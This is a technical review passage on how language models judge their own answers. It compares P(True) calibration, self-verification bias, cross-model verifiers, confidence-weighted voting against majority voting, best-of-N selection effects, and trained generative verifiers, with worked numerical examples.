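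*Know When You're Wrong* found much worse calibration than ranking, and attributes this to reinforcement learning pushing scores towards 0 and 1. Gemma 3 4B answered 53% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.41. Scoring every answer 1 would have given an error of 0.47. On GSM8K the model's calibration error was only 0.12, but it answered 86% of the questions correctly, so scoring every answer 1 would have given an error of 0.14.

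Results for commercial models are higher but less certain. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 5 had an AUROC of 0.959 and DeepSeek Flash 0.920 on 99 trivia questions. The models wrote out their confidence scores as numbers, and the AUROCs depend on the eight and nine errors mentioned above. Two rewordings of the question lowered Sonnet's AUROC to 0.927 and 0.909. With so few errors, marking mistakes also matter, and a manual check found that about a third of the apparent errors were correct answers or had a disputed answer key.

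Self-evaluation failed on questions about data tables. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models that judged their answers in a separate turn. Gemini scored 0.507 this way but 0.812 when it stated its confidence in words, so the method of asking caused at least part of the failure. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a P(True) AUROC of about 0.54 on one benchmark for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that reasoned before answering.

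### A model's own errors

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of every size. Answers from smaller models were always easier to classify as right or wrong. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

A model has trouble detecting its own errors because it tends to write answers that seem likely given what it has learned, and it is also likely to judge those answers true. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then judge that answer true for the same reason. A weaker model might answer "Vienna", which is easy to reject.

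However, a model's judgment of its own answer can add information beyond the probability of generating that answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions by always taking the most likely next token, then asked it for a Y/N verdict on each answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The probability of generating an answer predicted which errors the model would reject only about as well as chance (AUROC about 0.5), so the model must have used other information when judging.

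A model that accepts 68% of wrong answers may still rank answers well by P(Yes). The verdict alone has an AUROC of (0.98 + 0.32)/2, or 0.65, but the probabilities behind it could do much better if most of the accepted wrong answers had a lower P(Yes) than the accepted right ones. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of 0.88, based on the sensitivity that Kumaran and colleagues calculated from the verdicts. This estimate extrapolates from one cut-off and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold.

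In a second test on 1,929 of the questions, the prompt described every answer as "the candidate's answer", so Gemma had no label telling it which ones were its own. It accepted:

- 59% of its own wrong answers
- 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o
- 11% of answers that were on topic but clearly wrong
- 2% of answers from an unrelated subject.

The comparison exaggerates how much harder it is for a model to detect its own errors than another model's. GPT-4o wrote wrong answers for all the questions, including the majority that Gemma could answer, while Gemma's own errors were limited to the questions it got wrong.

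Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found the same tendency with medical images. Six open-weight models answered questions about the images and then judged their own answers, accepting on average 71% of the wrong ones. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six, with no indication of which model had written them. *Verification Mirage* adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, and found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

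Much of this effect could occur without any preference for familiar wording. A model judging its own error always faces a question it got wrong, but it may be able to answer a question that another model got wrong. When the models solved questions again without seeing the original wrong answer, they repeated it or gave a compatible one 79% of the time, so hiding the answer from the judge does little to prevent the error.

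### Judges from another family

A different model may know what the first one doesn't. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Each verifier reasoned in text and then gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", so the results concern verdicts and not P(True). Lu and colleagues measured the benefit as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

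In the trivia experiment above, Gemma 3 27B was right 75.5% of the time. Based on the shares of right and wrong answers it accepted, 81.6% of its accepted answers were right, a verifier gain of 6.1 percentage points. Lu and colleagues tested this measure by having 12 models sample up to ten answers until a verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted well how much accuracy improved.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

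Some of the contrast for strong models may come from the answers they checked. Keeping only the answers accepted by a verifier that passes 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones raises accuracy by 9.0 points if the solver is right half the time, but by only 1.5 points if it is right 95% of the time. A strong model's own answers leave less room for improvement than the average answer from other model families, and weaker models' errors are often easier to spot.

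Lu and colleagues compared base models in the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families with versions trained to reason. The trained versions accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but were more useful as verifiers for other families. One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The remaining errors are ones the model failed to catch during those checks, so it is likely to miss them again.

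The pattern is less regular among stronger models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers on very hard maths. All three most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. Gemini and GPT-5 both had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so GPT-5 did better on its own errors than on Gemini's. How convincing an error is can therefore matter more than which model made it.

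What the judge reads also matters. According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), seeing the reasoning behind an answer misled judges in much the same way whether they were judging their own answers or another model's. A probability read after the judge's own reasoning is less informative, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) suggests this is because the verdict word mostly copies a conclusion already in the text.

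Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems, and less on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku for repeated digits is much easier than solving it, but checking the date of a battle takes the same knowledge as giving the date.

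## Does picking the answer with the highest P(True) beat majority voting?

Picking the answer with the highest P(True) usually does not beat majority voting, at least on maths and reasoning problems. In the most direct test, it was less accurate than picking the most frequent answer. Weighting each vote by P(True) worked better, but it improved accuracy by only about 1%, and a later study of other confidence scores found no reliable gain from weighting.

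P(True) often has an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.87, but a pooled AUROC is weak evidence of how well the score picks among answers to the same question, even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions are easy, so 90% of the sampled answers are right, and half are hard, so 10% are right. A judge gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to a hard one a score of 0.1. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is 0.90. But all the candidates for any one question have the same score, so best-of-N picks at random and is right half the time overall. Majority voting over many samples would get nearly all the easy questions right, plus any hard ones where the wrong answers are so varied that none is as common as the right one.

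### Ranking answers to the same question

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that avoids this problem, called within-question discrimination. It pairs each right answer with each wrong answer to the same question and is the percentage of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Random scores would get 50%. A question with 15 right answers out of 30 contributes 15 × 15 = 225 pairs, while one with 29 right answers contributes only 29, so the measure gives most weight to questions that are hardest to decide by voting.

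They used nine open-weight models, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, and sampled 30 solutions to each of about 17,000 questions. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Big-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles). To get P(True), they asked each model to rate its confidence in its own solution as 0 or 1 and read the probability of "1". They avoided the words "True" and "False" because these were the answers to some of the questions.

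| Confidence score | Within-question discrimination | Calibration error | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 18.6 |
| Probability of generating the solution, adjusted for length | 59.0% | 0.090 | 14.6 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 14.4 |
| Stated verdict, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 11.1 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for choosing an answer. The calibration errors were measured after temperature scaling, a correction that fits one parameter to labelled data. If a model nearly always gives the verdict 1, this correction can give nearly every answer the same score, close to the model's overall accuracy, like the constant score that Matta and colleagues describe.

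It helps to check how the measure handles ties before reusing it. The published formula gives them no credit. Under that formula, a score that can only be 0 or 1 would probably fall far below 50% because it ties so often, so the reported figures presumably count a tie as half.

P(True) beat chance for every model on every benchmark, but its within-question discrimination ranged from 53.5% (Qwen2.5 72B on Big-Bench Hard) to 81.4% (a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K). The gap between pooled and within-question results varies too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested a purpose-built verifier that assigns a P(Yes) to proposed software fixes. Its AUROC was 0.79 across all fixes and 0.75 among fixes for the same task. This drop is much smaller than the one *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found for a score based on token probabilities.

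### Weighting the votes

Taubenfeld and colleagues used these scores in a weighted vote, a version of the hybrid method introduced earlier. If an answer has confidence c, its vote counts for

weight = e^(c/T)

They also rescale the weights to sum to one, which does not change the winner. The temperature T controls how strongly confidence affects each vote's weight. When T is very high, all votes count equally, as in majority voting, and when it is very low, the single most confident answer wins.

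P(True) scores for the same question are often close together, so the weighting needs a low temperature T to separate them. At T = 1, an answer with a score of 0.97 gets only 1.07 times the weight of one with 0.90. At T = 0.05, it gets about four times the weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T for each model on a labelled tenth of the data. When they skipped this step and used P(True) itself as the weight, the average saving in samples fell from 46% to 32%. The best version of the method therefore needs some labelled questions, although the judging itself does not.

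They also tested two simpler uses of P(True). These are the average changes in accuracy relative to majority voting with the same number of samples:

| Method | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Return the answer with the highest P(True) | −1.9% | −4.5% |
| Majority voting, with P(True) used only to break ties | +1.3% | +0.7% |
| Majority voting weighted by P(True) | +1.6% | +1.1% |

If a model gets 70% of questions right by majority voting over ten samples, these percentages mean it would get about 66.9% right by picking the answer with the highest P(True) and 70.8% with weighted votes. Picking the highest P(True) among ten answers was only as good as a majority vote over about five. This method ignores how often each answer appears, and it can fail because of a single wrong answer with an unusually high score.

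Tie-breaking alone produced most of the gain with five samples, when splits such as 2–2–1 are common, and a smaller share with ten. This resembles the earlier grading results, where probabilities helped mainly by separating answers with the same grade.

The 46% saving in samples and the 1.1% gain in accuracy describe the same result. The saving looks much larger because majority voting improves so slowly after ten samples that it needs almost nine more to gain that 1.1%. The saving is still worthwhile if sampling takes a lot of compute. If the software can reuse its computations from writing the solution, each judgment adds only about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token to a solution that typically runs to hundreds of tokens.

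Other information about the samples can be more useful than P(True) for choosing an answer. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model on labelled questions. Its five inputs included the length of each answer, how common the answer was, and how similar the reasoning was across the solutions that reached it. None of the five was a truth judgment. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ranker beat both majority voting and P(True)-weighted voting on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and HotpotQA. On PopQA, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than majority voting was with 99. On MATH problems, its advantage over the other methods was less consistent.

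### No significant gain in 280 comparisons

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a much less favourable result for weighted voting. The study sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as two models. The questions came from three maths benchmarks, a set of difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and MMLU-Pro. Six of the voting methods each used one confidence signal, such as token probability, solution length or agreement between samples, and a seventh combined all six signals.

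Across the 280 combinations of seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks, no method was significantly better than majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five combinations had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

Weighted voting rarely changed the outcome. It agreed with majority voting in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions and was right in 56.3% of the 1,010 where they disagreed. If majority voting was right in the rest of those disagreements, weighting gained a net 128 correct decisions, or about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

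Few votes change because overturning a majority takes a large difference in weights. In a 5–3 vote, the three minority answers need an average weight at least 1.67 times that of the other five. Scores of 0.95 and 0.85, used directly as weights, have a ratio of only 1.12.

The 280 tests are weaker evidence against weighting than they might seem, because the 1,010 disagreements average fewer than four per combination. Even if a combination had four disagreements and all of them favoured weighted voting, a one-sided test would give a p-value of 0.06. To be significant after correction for 280 tests, a combination would need at least 13 disagreements, all in the same direction. Althoubi notes that having so few disagreements makes the tests conservative. Large gains are unlikely given these results, but gains of the size that Taubenfeld and colleagues found can't be ruled out. Their average gain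 with ten samples, taken over about 150,000 pairs of a model and a question, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.96% to 1.10%.

The two studies also tested different things. Althoubi's signals included a group called probes, one of which was a self-verification score, but Althoubi does not specify whether this score supplied the voting weights. The result therefore concerns confidence weighting in general and may not involve P(True). It also does not cover best-of-N, because every method tested was a form of voting.

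Some of the models also left little room for improvement. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B got 94.8% of the MATH-500 problems right with one sample and 96.4% with eight votes. On only 3.4% of problems, fewer than half of its samples were right, compared with 11.4% when reasoning was off. Its remaining errors were also harder to outvote, because two wrong answers to the same problem matched 51% of the time, compared with 38% when reasoning was off. This can't be the whole explanation, because weighting also brought no significant gain for the half of the models that ran without reasoning.

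Higher confidence can even be evidence against an answer. When Althoubi fitted the six-signal combination to Qwen3 8B, a higher probability for the answer's tokens counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off, but against it with reasoning on. A likely reason is that the model has already committed to an answer by the end of its reasoning, so a high probability reflects that commitment rather than correctness. P(True) measured after a long solution could have a similar weakness.

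Agreement between samples was the strongest single signal in the study. On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, combining six signals gave almost exactly the same AUROC as agreement alone. Majority voting is a hard baseline to beat because it already uses agreement.

### Confidence without a judge

Self-certainty needs no second prompt. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, calculate it from the probabilities that the model produces while writing a solution. At each step they measure how far the distribution over the next token is from uniform, then average over the n tokens of the solution. If the vocabulary has V tokens and p(j) is the probability of token j at a given step,

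self-certainty = average over steps of [ −(1/V) × sum over j of ln(V × p(j)) ]

With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform distribution scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The measure depends on the whole distribution, including tokens the model did not choose, but it does not include a judgment of whether the answer is true.

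The main tests of self-certainty used Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K, and a benchmark that asks for the output of short programs. Choosing the most self-certain answer averaged 52.7% accuracy, above the 47.9% from taking the first usable answer but below the 56.2% from majority voting. It also improved less with extra samples. On MATH, going from 8 to 64 samples raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 56.7%, while majority voting rose from 58.6% to 63.4%.

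Kang and colleagues then combined the two by giving more votes to answers with a higher rank:

votes = (N − rank + 1)^a

With eight samples and a = 1.2, the most self-certain answer gets about 12 votes and the least self-certain gets one. The votes depend only on the order of the scores, so scores that are too close together are not a problem. The best setting averaged 56.5%, 0.4 points above majority voting. On MATH with 64 samples, the gain was 0.7 points. These small gains are close to those from P(True)-weighted voting. Neither study tested the other's score, so it is unclear which is better on the same samples.

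A confidence score can fail badly when it ignores vote counts. In another experiment, they grouped the samples by final answer and chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty, however often it appeared. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with eight samples to 32.9% with 64. More samples bring more wrong answers that appear only once, and the average for each of these is a single score, which can easily be extreme. Adding up the scores for each answer instead gave 59.1% with eight samples and 63.5% with 64, slightly better than majority voting.

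### What a large number of samples can achieve

As the number of samples grows, majority voting settles on the model's most common answer, so it gets a question right only if the correct answer is more common than every wrong one. Iyengar reports that majority voting with Llama 3 8B stayed near 43% on MATH even though 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer among up to 10,000 samples. Using a good judge to choose among the samples could therefore work much better than voting.

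How much better depends on the judge's errors. Suppose a fraction p of a model's answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. Out of all sampled answers, a share tp are right and accepted, and a share f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. A randomly chosen accepted answer is therefore right with probability

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. Reducing f to 0.03 raises it to 88%. More samples do not change this figure, only the chance that the judge accepts something. For N samples, Iyengar multiplies the formula by the chance of at least one acceptance, which is 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = tp + f(1 − p). Counting a question with no accepted answer as a failure gives these results:

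| Samples | At least one answer is right | Accepted answer is right, f = 0.3 | Accepted answer is right, f = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 53% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% | 86% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 43% | 88% |

The judge multiplies the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), by t/f. The odds start at 0.25, so a judge with t/f = 3 raises them to 0.75, and one with t/f = 30 raises them to 7.5. A judge that already accepts most right answers therefore improves mainly by accepting fewer wrong ones. With f = 0.3, raising t from 0.9 to 1 would only increase the chance that an accepted answer is right from 43% to 45%.

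The improvement over a random sample also equals p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, which follows from a result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025). The improvement is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative when it accepts wrong answers more often.

Weighted voting has a different limit, which is that a higher average weight may not make up for the right answer being less common. With many samples, an answer's total weight is proportional to its frequency times its average weight. If the right answer makes up 20% of samples and the most common wrong answer 30%, the right one wins only if its average weight is more than 1.5 times as high. If their average weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the ratio is only 1.29, so the wrong answer wins. A lower temperature magnifies the difference in weights, but it also brings the method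 closer to picking the answer with the single highest score.

### The highest scores decide

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N answers instead of accepting answers above a fixed cut-off. As N grows, the highest score tends to rise, so the result depends on how many of an ever smaller group of top-scoring answers are right.

The ROC curve describes this. It plots t against f as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest, and AUROC is the area under it. Near the start of the curve the judge accepts only answers with the very highest scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the slope there determines the accuracy with unlimited samples. If the slope is m, the limit is

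mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the accepted-answer formula with m in place of t/f. If the judge gives some right answers a higher score than any wrong one, the limit is 100%. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to get the highest scores, m is 1 and the limit is p, the accuracy of choosing at random.

A judge can have a good AUROC and still reach a poor limit. Consider two judges that give answers a high, medium or low score, with ties broken at random:

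| Score | Judge A, right answers | Judge A, wrong answers | Judge B, right answers | Judge B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 35% | 49.5% |
| Low | 10% | 80% | 35% | 49.5% |

Judge A has an AUROC of 0.815 and Judge B only 0.645. If 20% of the model's answers are right, best-of-N gives these accuracies:

| Samples | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
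| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 39% | 33% |
| 16 | 29% | 65% |
| 64 | 20% | 87% |

Judge A is better with four samples, because the highest score is usually medium, and two thirds of A's medium-scoring answers are right. With 16 samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets a high score, and only 20% of A's high-scoring answers are right. With 64 samples, A is no longer useful for picking an answer. Judge B's scores don't separate most right answers from wrong ones, but its high scores are reliable, so more samples help.

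Dorner and colleagues proved that accuracy with many samples generally cannot be predicted from accuracy with few. Even if a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, accuracy might stop rising immediately or eventually reach 100%. When they tested Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers on GSM8K and MATH-500, verifiers that performed almost equally on individual questions with a few samples diverged with many. A comparison of P(True) with majority voting over five or ten samples is therefore weak evidence of how P(True) would do with a thousand.

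Their paper also compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a cut-off. With s = 0.42 in the earlier example, this takes 2.4 samples on average. Both methods approach the same accuracy as the number of samples grows, but rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve has no dips like those in Judge A's. However, its samples are harder to draw in parallel, and a designer has to choose the cut-off without knowing each question's ROC curve.

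Another way to rely less on a single high score is to repeat best-of-N on random subsets of the samples and return the answer that wins most often. *Majority of the Bests* does this by bootstrapping, or resampling from the answers already drawn. Suppose best-of-N would return the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. One run is right only 40% of the time, but the most frequent winner over many independent runs is almost always right. Bootstrapped runs reuse one set of samples, so they carry less information than independent runs. The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and reward model. Those tests used scores from trained reward models, so they don't measure how much the method would improve selection by P(True).

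### How real judges compare

Iyengar's analysis includes verdicts from eight language-model judges on solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.8. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges helped little. A majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted slightly more right answers (96%) but also more wrong ones (53%).

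On GPQA, the judges shared fewer errors. With nine calls instead of one, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. Iyengar found that final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64.

Choosing the answer with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, also worked on MATH-500 but failed on GPQA. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answers were right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random choice among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, they were right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict. Judges A and B above differ in the same way, though the GPQA result may have other causes. The safest way to choose between these methods is to test them on a small set of labelled questions from the intended task.

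Picking the top-scoring answer is most attractive when matching answers can't be counted as votes. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so majority voting on code is no better than choosing at random unless the system can run the programs and compare what they do. On a code-generation benchmark, self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, with two models. For the software fixes mentioned earlier, Iyengar found that when there were at least two candidates, choosing the one with the highest P(Yes) beat choosing at random among those above a cut-off, for every cut-off tested. With only one candidate, requiring a P(Yes) of at least 0.5 lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system rejected some correct fixes and had no others to use.

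### Selection inflates the score

The winning answer's score tends to overstate its chance of being right. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question, each with a 50% chance of being right, and the judge scores each one 0.5 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.68. The winning answer is still right only half the time, because the noise is unrelated to whether an answer is right. With 64 answers, the winning score would average about 0.73.

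Inflation also weakens any cut-off on the top score. A system that answers only if the top score exceeds 0.65 would answer 7% of such questions with one sample and 67% with 16, and half its answers would be right in both cases.

Real scores contain some information as well as noise. Suppose the true chances of being right also vary between answers, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge adds the same amount of noise as before. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 0.75 and is right about 62% of the time. Selection improves accuracy by 12 or 13 points, but the score rises by twice as much. Scores would not be inflated if each one equalled the answer's true chance of being right. Good average calibration is not enough, because errors that cancel out over all answers no longer cancel when a system keeps only the highest scores.

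Measuring calibration on all sampled answers can therefore hide this problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) instead computes calibration error and Brier score only on the answers that best-of-N selects. A system that reports its confidence to users should also be evaluated on its selected answers, with the same number of samples it will use in practice, because a correction fitted to the best of four answers would be too small for the best of 64.

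## How much better does a judge rank after training on labelled answers?

Training on labelled answers makes a judge much better at picking out correct solutions to maths problems. In *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), using a trained verifier to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. But majority voting, which picks the most common answer, also improves on a single sample, so it is a harder baseline. Trained verifiers in later work have beaten it by 1 to 15 percentage points, though at least one large verifier did worse.

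### Fine-tuning on "Yes" and "No"

A generative verifier is a language model that has learned to judge answers by predicting a word. To train one, Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from a model and labelled each as right or wrong. After each solution they added the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and fine-tuned the verifier to continue with the word that matched the label. The score of a new solution is then

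score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

The training loss is the negative natural log of the probability the verifier assigns to the correct word. If it assigns 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.22 when the solution is right and 1.61 when the solution is wrong, so the loss is largest for confident errors.

This loss is lowest when P(Yes) equals the actual frequency of right answers, so it encourages calibration, but only for the mix of right and wrong answers in the training data. Zhang and colleagues balanced that mix so that half the solutions were right. A score of 0.5 therefore means a solution looks equally typical of right and wrong ones. If that solution comes from a model that is right 73% of the time, it has a 73% chance of being right. Correcting for the mix shifts every score in the same direction and doesn't change the ranking, but the correction is needed when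 a system compares scores with a cut-off.

The same model can also keep learning to solve problems:

total loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions

The second term trains the verifier to write the correct solutions itself. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for two tasks that involve manipulating strings of text. Adding this term improved verification on every task, but setting λ too high made verification worse.

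The usual alternative at the time was a classifier, which scores an answer by applying the logistic function to the logit of one special token. The Yes/No verifier performed about as well as a classifier or slightly better. This is unsurprising, because a rescaled P(Yes) is also the logistic function applied to the difference between two logits. The improvement over an untrained judge comes from the labels, and scoring with the word "Yes" adds little.

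The direct format is still in use. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 7B verifier fine-tuned on 31,701 labelled answers. The verifier replies with one word, and the score is the rescaled P(Yes) for the first token.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a larger advantage for generative scoring on autoformalization, the translation of problems into a formal language that a solver program can check. A generative verifier had an AUROC of about 0.96, compared with at most 0.80 for a reward model that scored each step and then combined the scores. The models differed in more than their scoring method, since the verifier judged whole translations and the reward model judged steps. Using the verifier to choose the best of eight candidates from mixed pools still succeeded only 64% of the time, compared with 58% for a random choice.

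### Writing a check before the verdict

The larger gains in *Generative Verifiers* came from having the verifier write out a check of the solution before answering "Yes" or "No". Because P(Yes) then depends on which check the verifier happens to write, Zhang and colleagues sampled K checks, v₁ to v_K, and averaged:

score = (1/K) × sum over k of P("Yes" | problem, solution, v_k, question)

Most experiments used K = 32 sampled checks, but two already beat a single check written by always taking the most likely token.

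One GSM8K problem shows how a written check can help. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time was spent editing. The solution being judged correctly finds a total of 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gives 12% instead of 20%. A classifier scored this solution 0.84, while the average P(Yes) after written checks was 0.25.

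Training this kind of verifier takes example checks as well as labels. For the string tasks, a program wrote perfect checks. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the checks and kept those whose final verdict matched the label. A model that guesses would pass this filter half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution, which is another solution to the same problem that reached the correct answer. This made errors easier to find. They also dropped a solution if half or more of its checks disagreed with its label.

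Gemini had the reference solution only while writing the examples. The verifier did not have it during fine-tuning or use, so it had to learn to find errors without it. Checks written with a reference produced a significantly better verifier, as did using several checks per solution.

The method affected the verifier's writing. The verifier sometimes mentions an "expected answer" it was never shown. In one check of the song problem, it also marks the correct total of 7.5 hours as an error before finding the real mistake, so it can reach a correct verdict through partly faulty reasoning.

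### The gains in 2024

For the GSM8K result, a Gemma 2 verifier with 9 billion parameters ranked solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the much harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions per problem. On the string tasks, a 2-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would achieve.

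These figures are mainly of historical interest. A small open-weight model such as Gemma 3 12B now does about as well on GSM8K with one attempt per problem as Gemini 1.0 Pro did with 16 attempts and a verifier.

The comparisons between methods have aged better. On four maths subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, most of the gain came from having any trained verifier:

| Subject | One solution | Classifier, best of 32 | Written checks, best of 32 |
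|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Written checks helped more on the harder subjects, which also differed most from the training problems. Written checks also outperformed verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

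Without this training, Gemini 1.0 Pro was a worse judge than the trained Gemma models, although it was more capable and had written their training examples. Part of the gap may come from how Zhang and colleagues scored Gemini. They sampled 32 checks from it too, but took the majority verdict instead of averaging probabilities, and majority verdicts leave many solutions tied.

Reinforcement learning can improve written checks further. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, first fine-tuned verifiers on checks that a small model had written with the correct solution in view. They then rewarded the verifiers for reaching correct verdicts. The score was the share of "True" verdicts over 16 sampled checks, so it discarded the probability behind each verdict. They used these scores to weight votes among 16 solutions to problems from five maths benchmarks:

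| Size of solver and verifier | One solution | Majority voting | Weighted, after fine-tuning only | Weighted, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 49.2% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 57.3% | 61.8% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

For the smaller model, imitating written checks did not help until reinforcement learning followed. The final gains over majority voting were 2.5 and 1.2 points, much smaller than the gains over a single solution.

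### Reading a score from the end of the solution

A separate check makes the system process or write more text for every solution. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, avoid this by training a model to leave a score in its next-token probabilities when it finishes a solution. They choose a token that the model never normally uses and read its probability p immediately after the end of the solution. The score is

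score = β × (ln p − c)

where c is the average of ln p in the original model. For their Qwen models, c was −23 and β was 0.1. A probability of e^(−23), about one in ten billion, therefore scores 0, and a probability of e^(−13), about two in a million, scores 1.

The training problems have known answers, so each solution gets a verified reward of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning trains the model to get higher rewards, while an additional loss, (score − reward)², trains the score to match the reward.

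The formula comes from the earlier rule for the best policy under a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which multiplies each option's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. Here the option is the unused token, which the model should produce if the solution is right. Because the token's original probability is tiny, rescaling has little effect, and solving for the reward gives the score above.

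An ordinary word such as "Yes" would not work with these settings. With β = 0.1, the token's probability has to rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, after a right solution. "Yes" starts with a probability of about e^(−9) after a finished solution, so its probability would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard fine-tuning loss, which pushes the chosen token's probability towards 1 after a right solution, and found that it interfered with learning to solve problems. The LaSeR score avoids most of this interference because the token remains extremely unlikely.

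This is not a truth-judgment probability in the usual sense, because the prompt contains no question about whether the answer is true and the token gets its meaning only from training. The method requires at most one additional token per solution.

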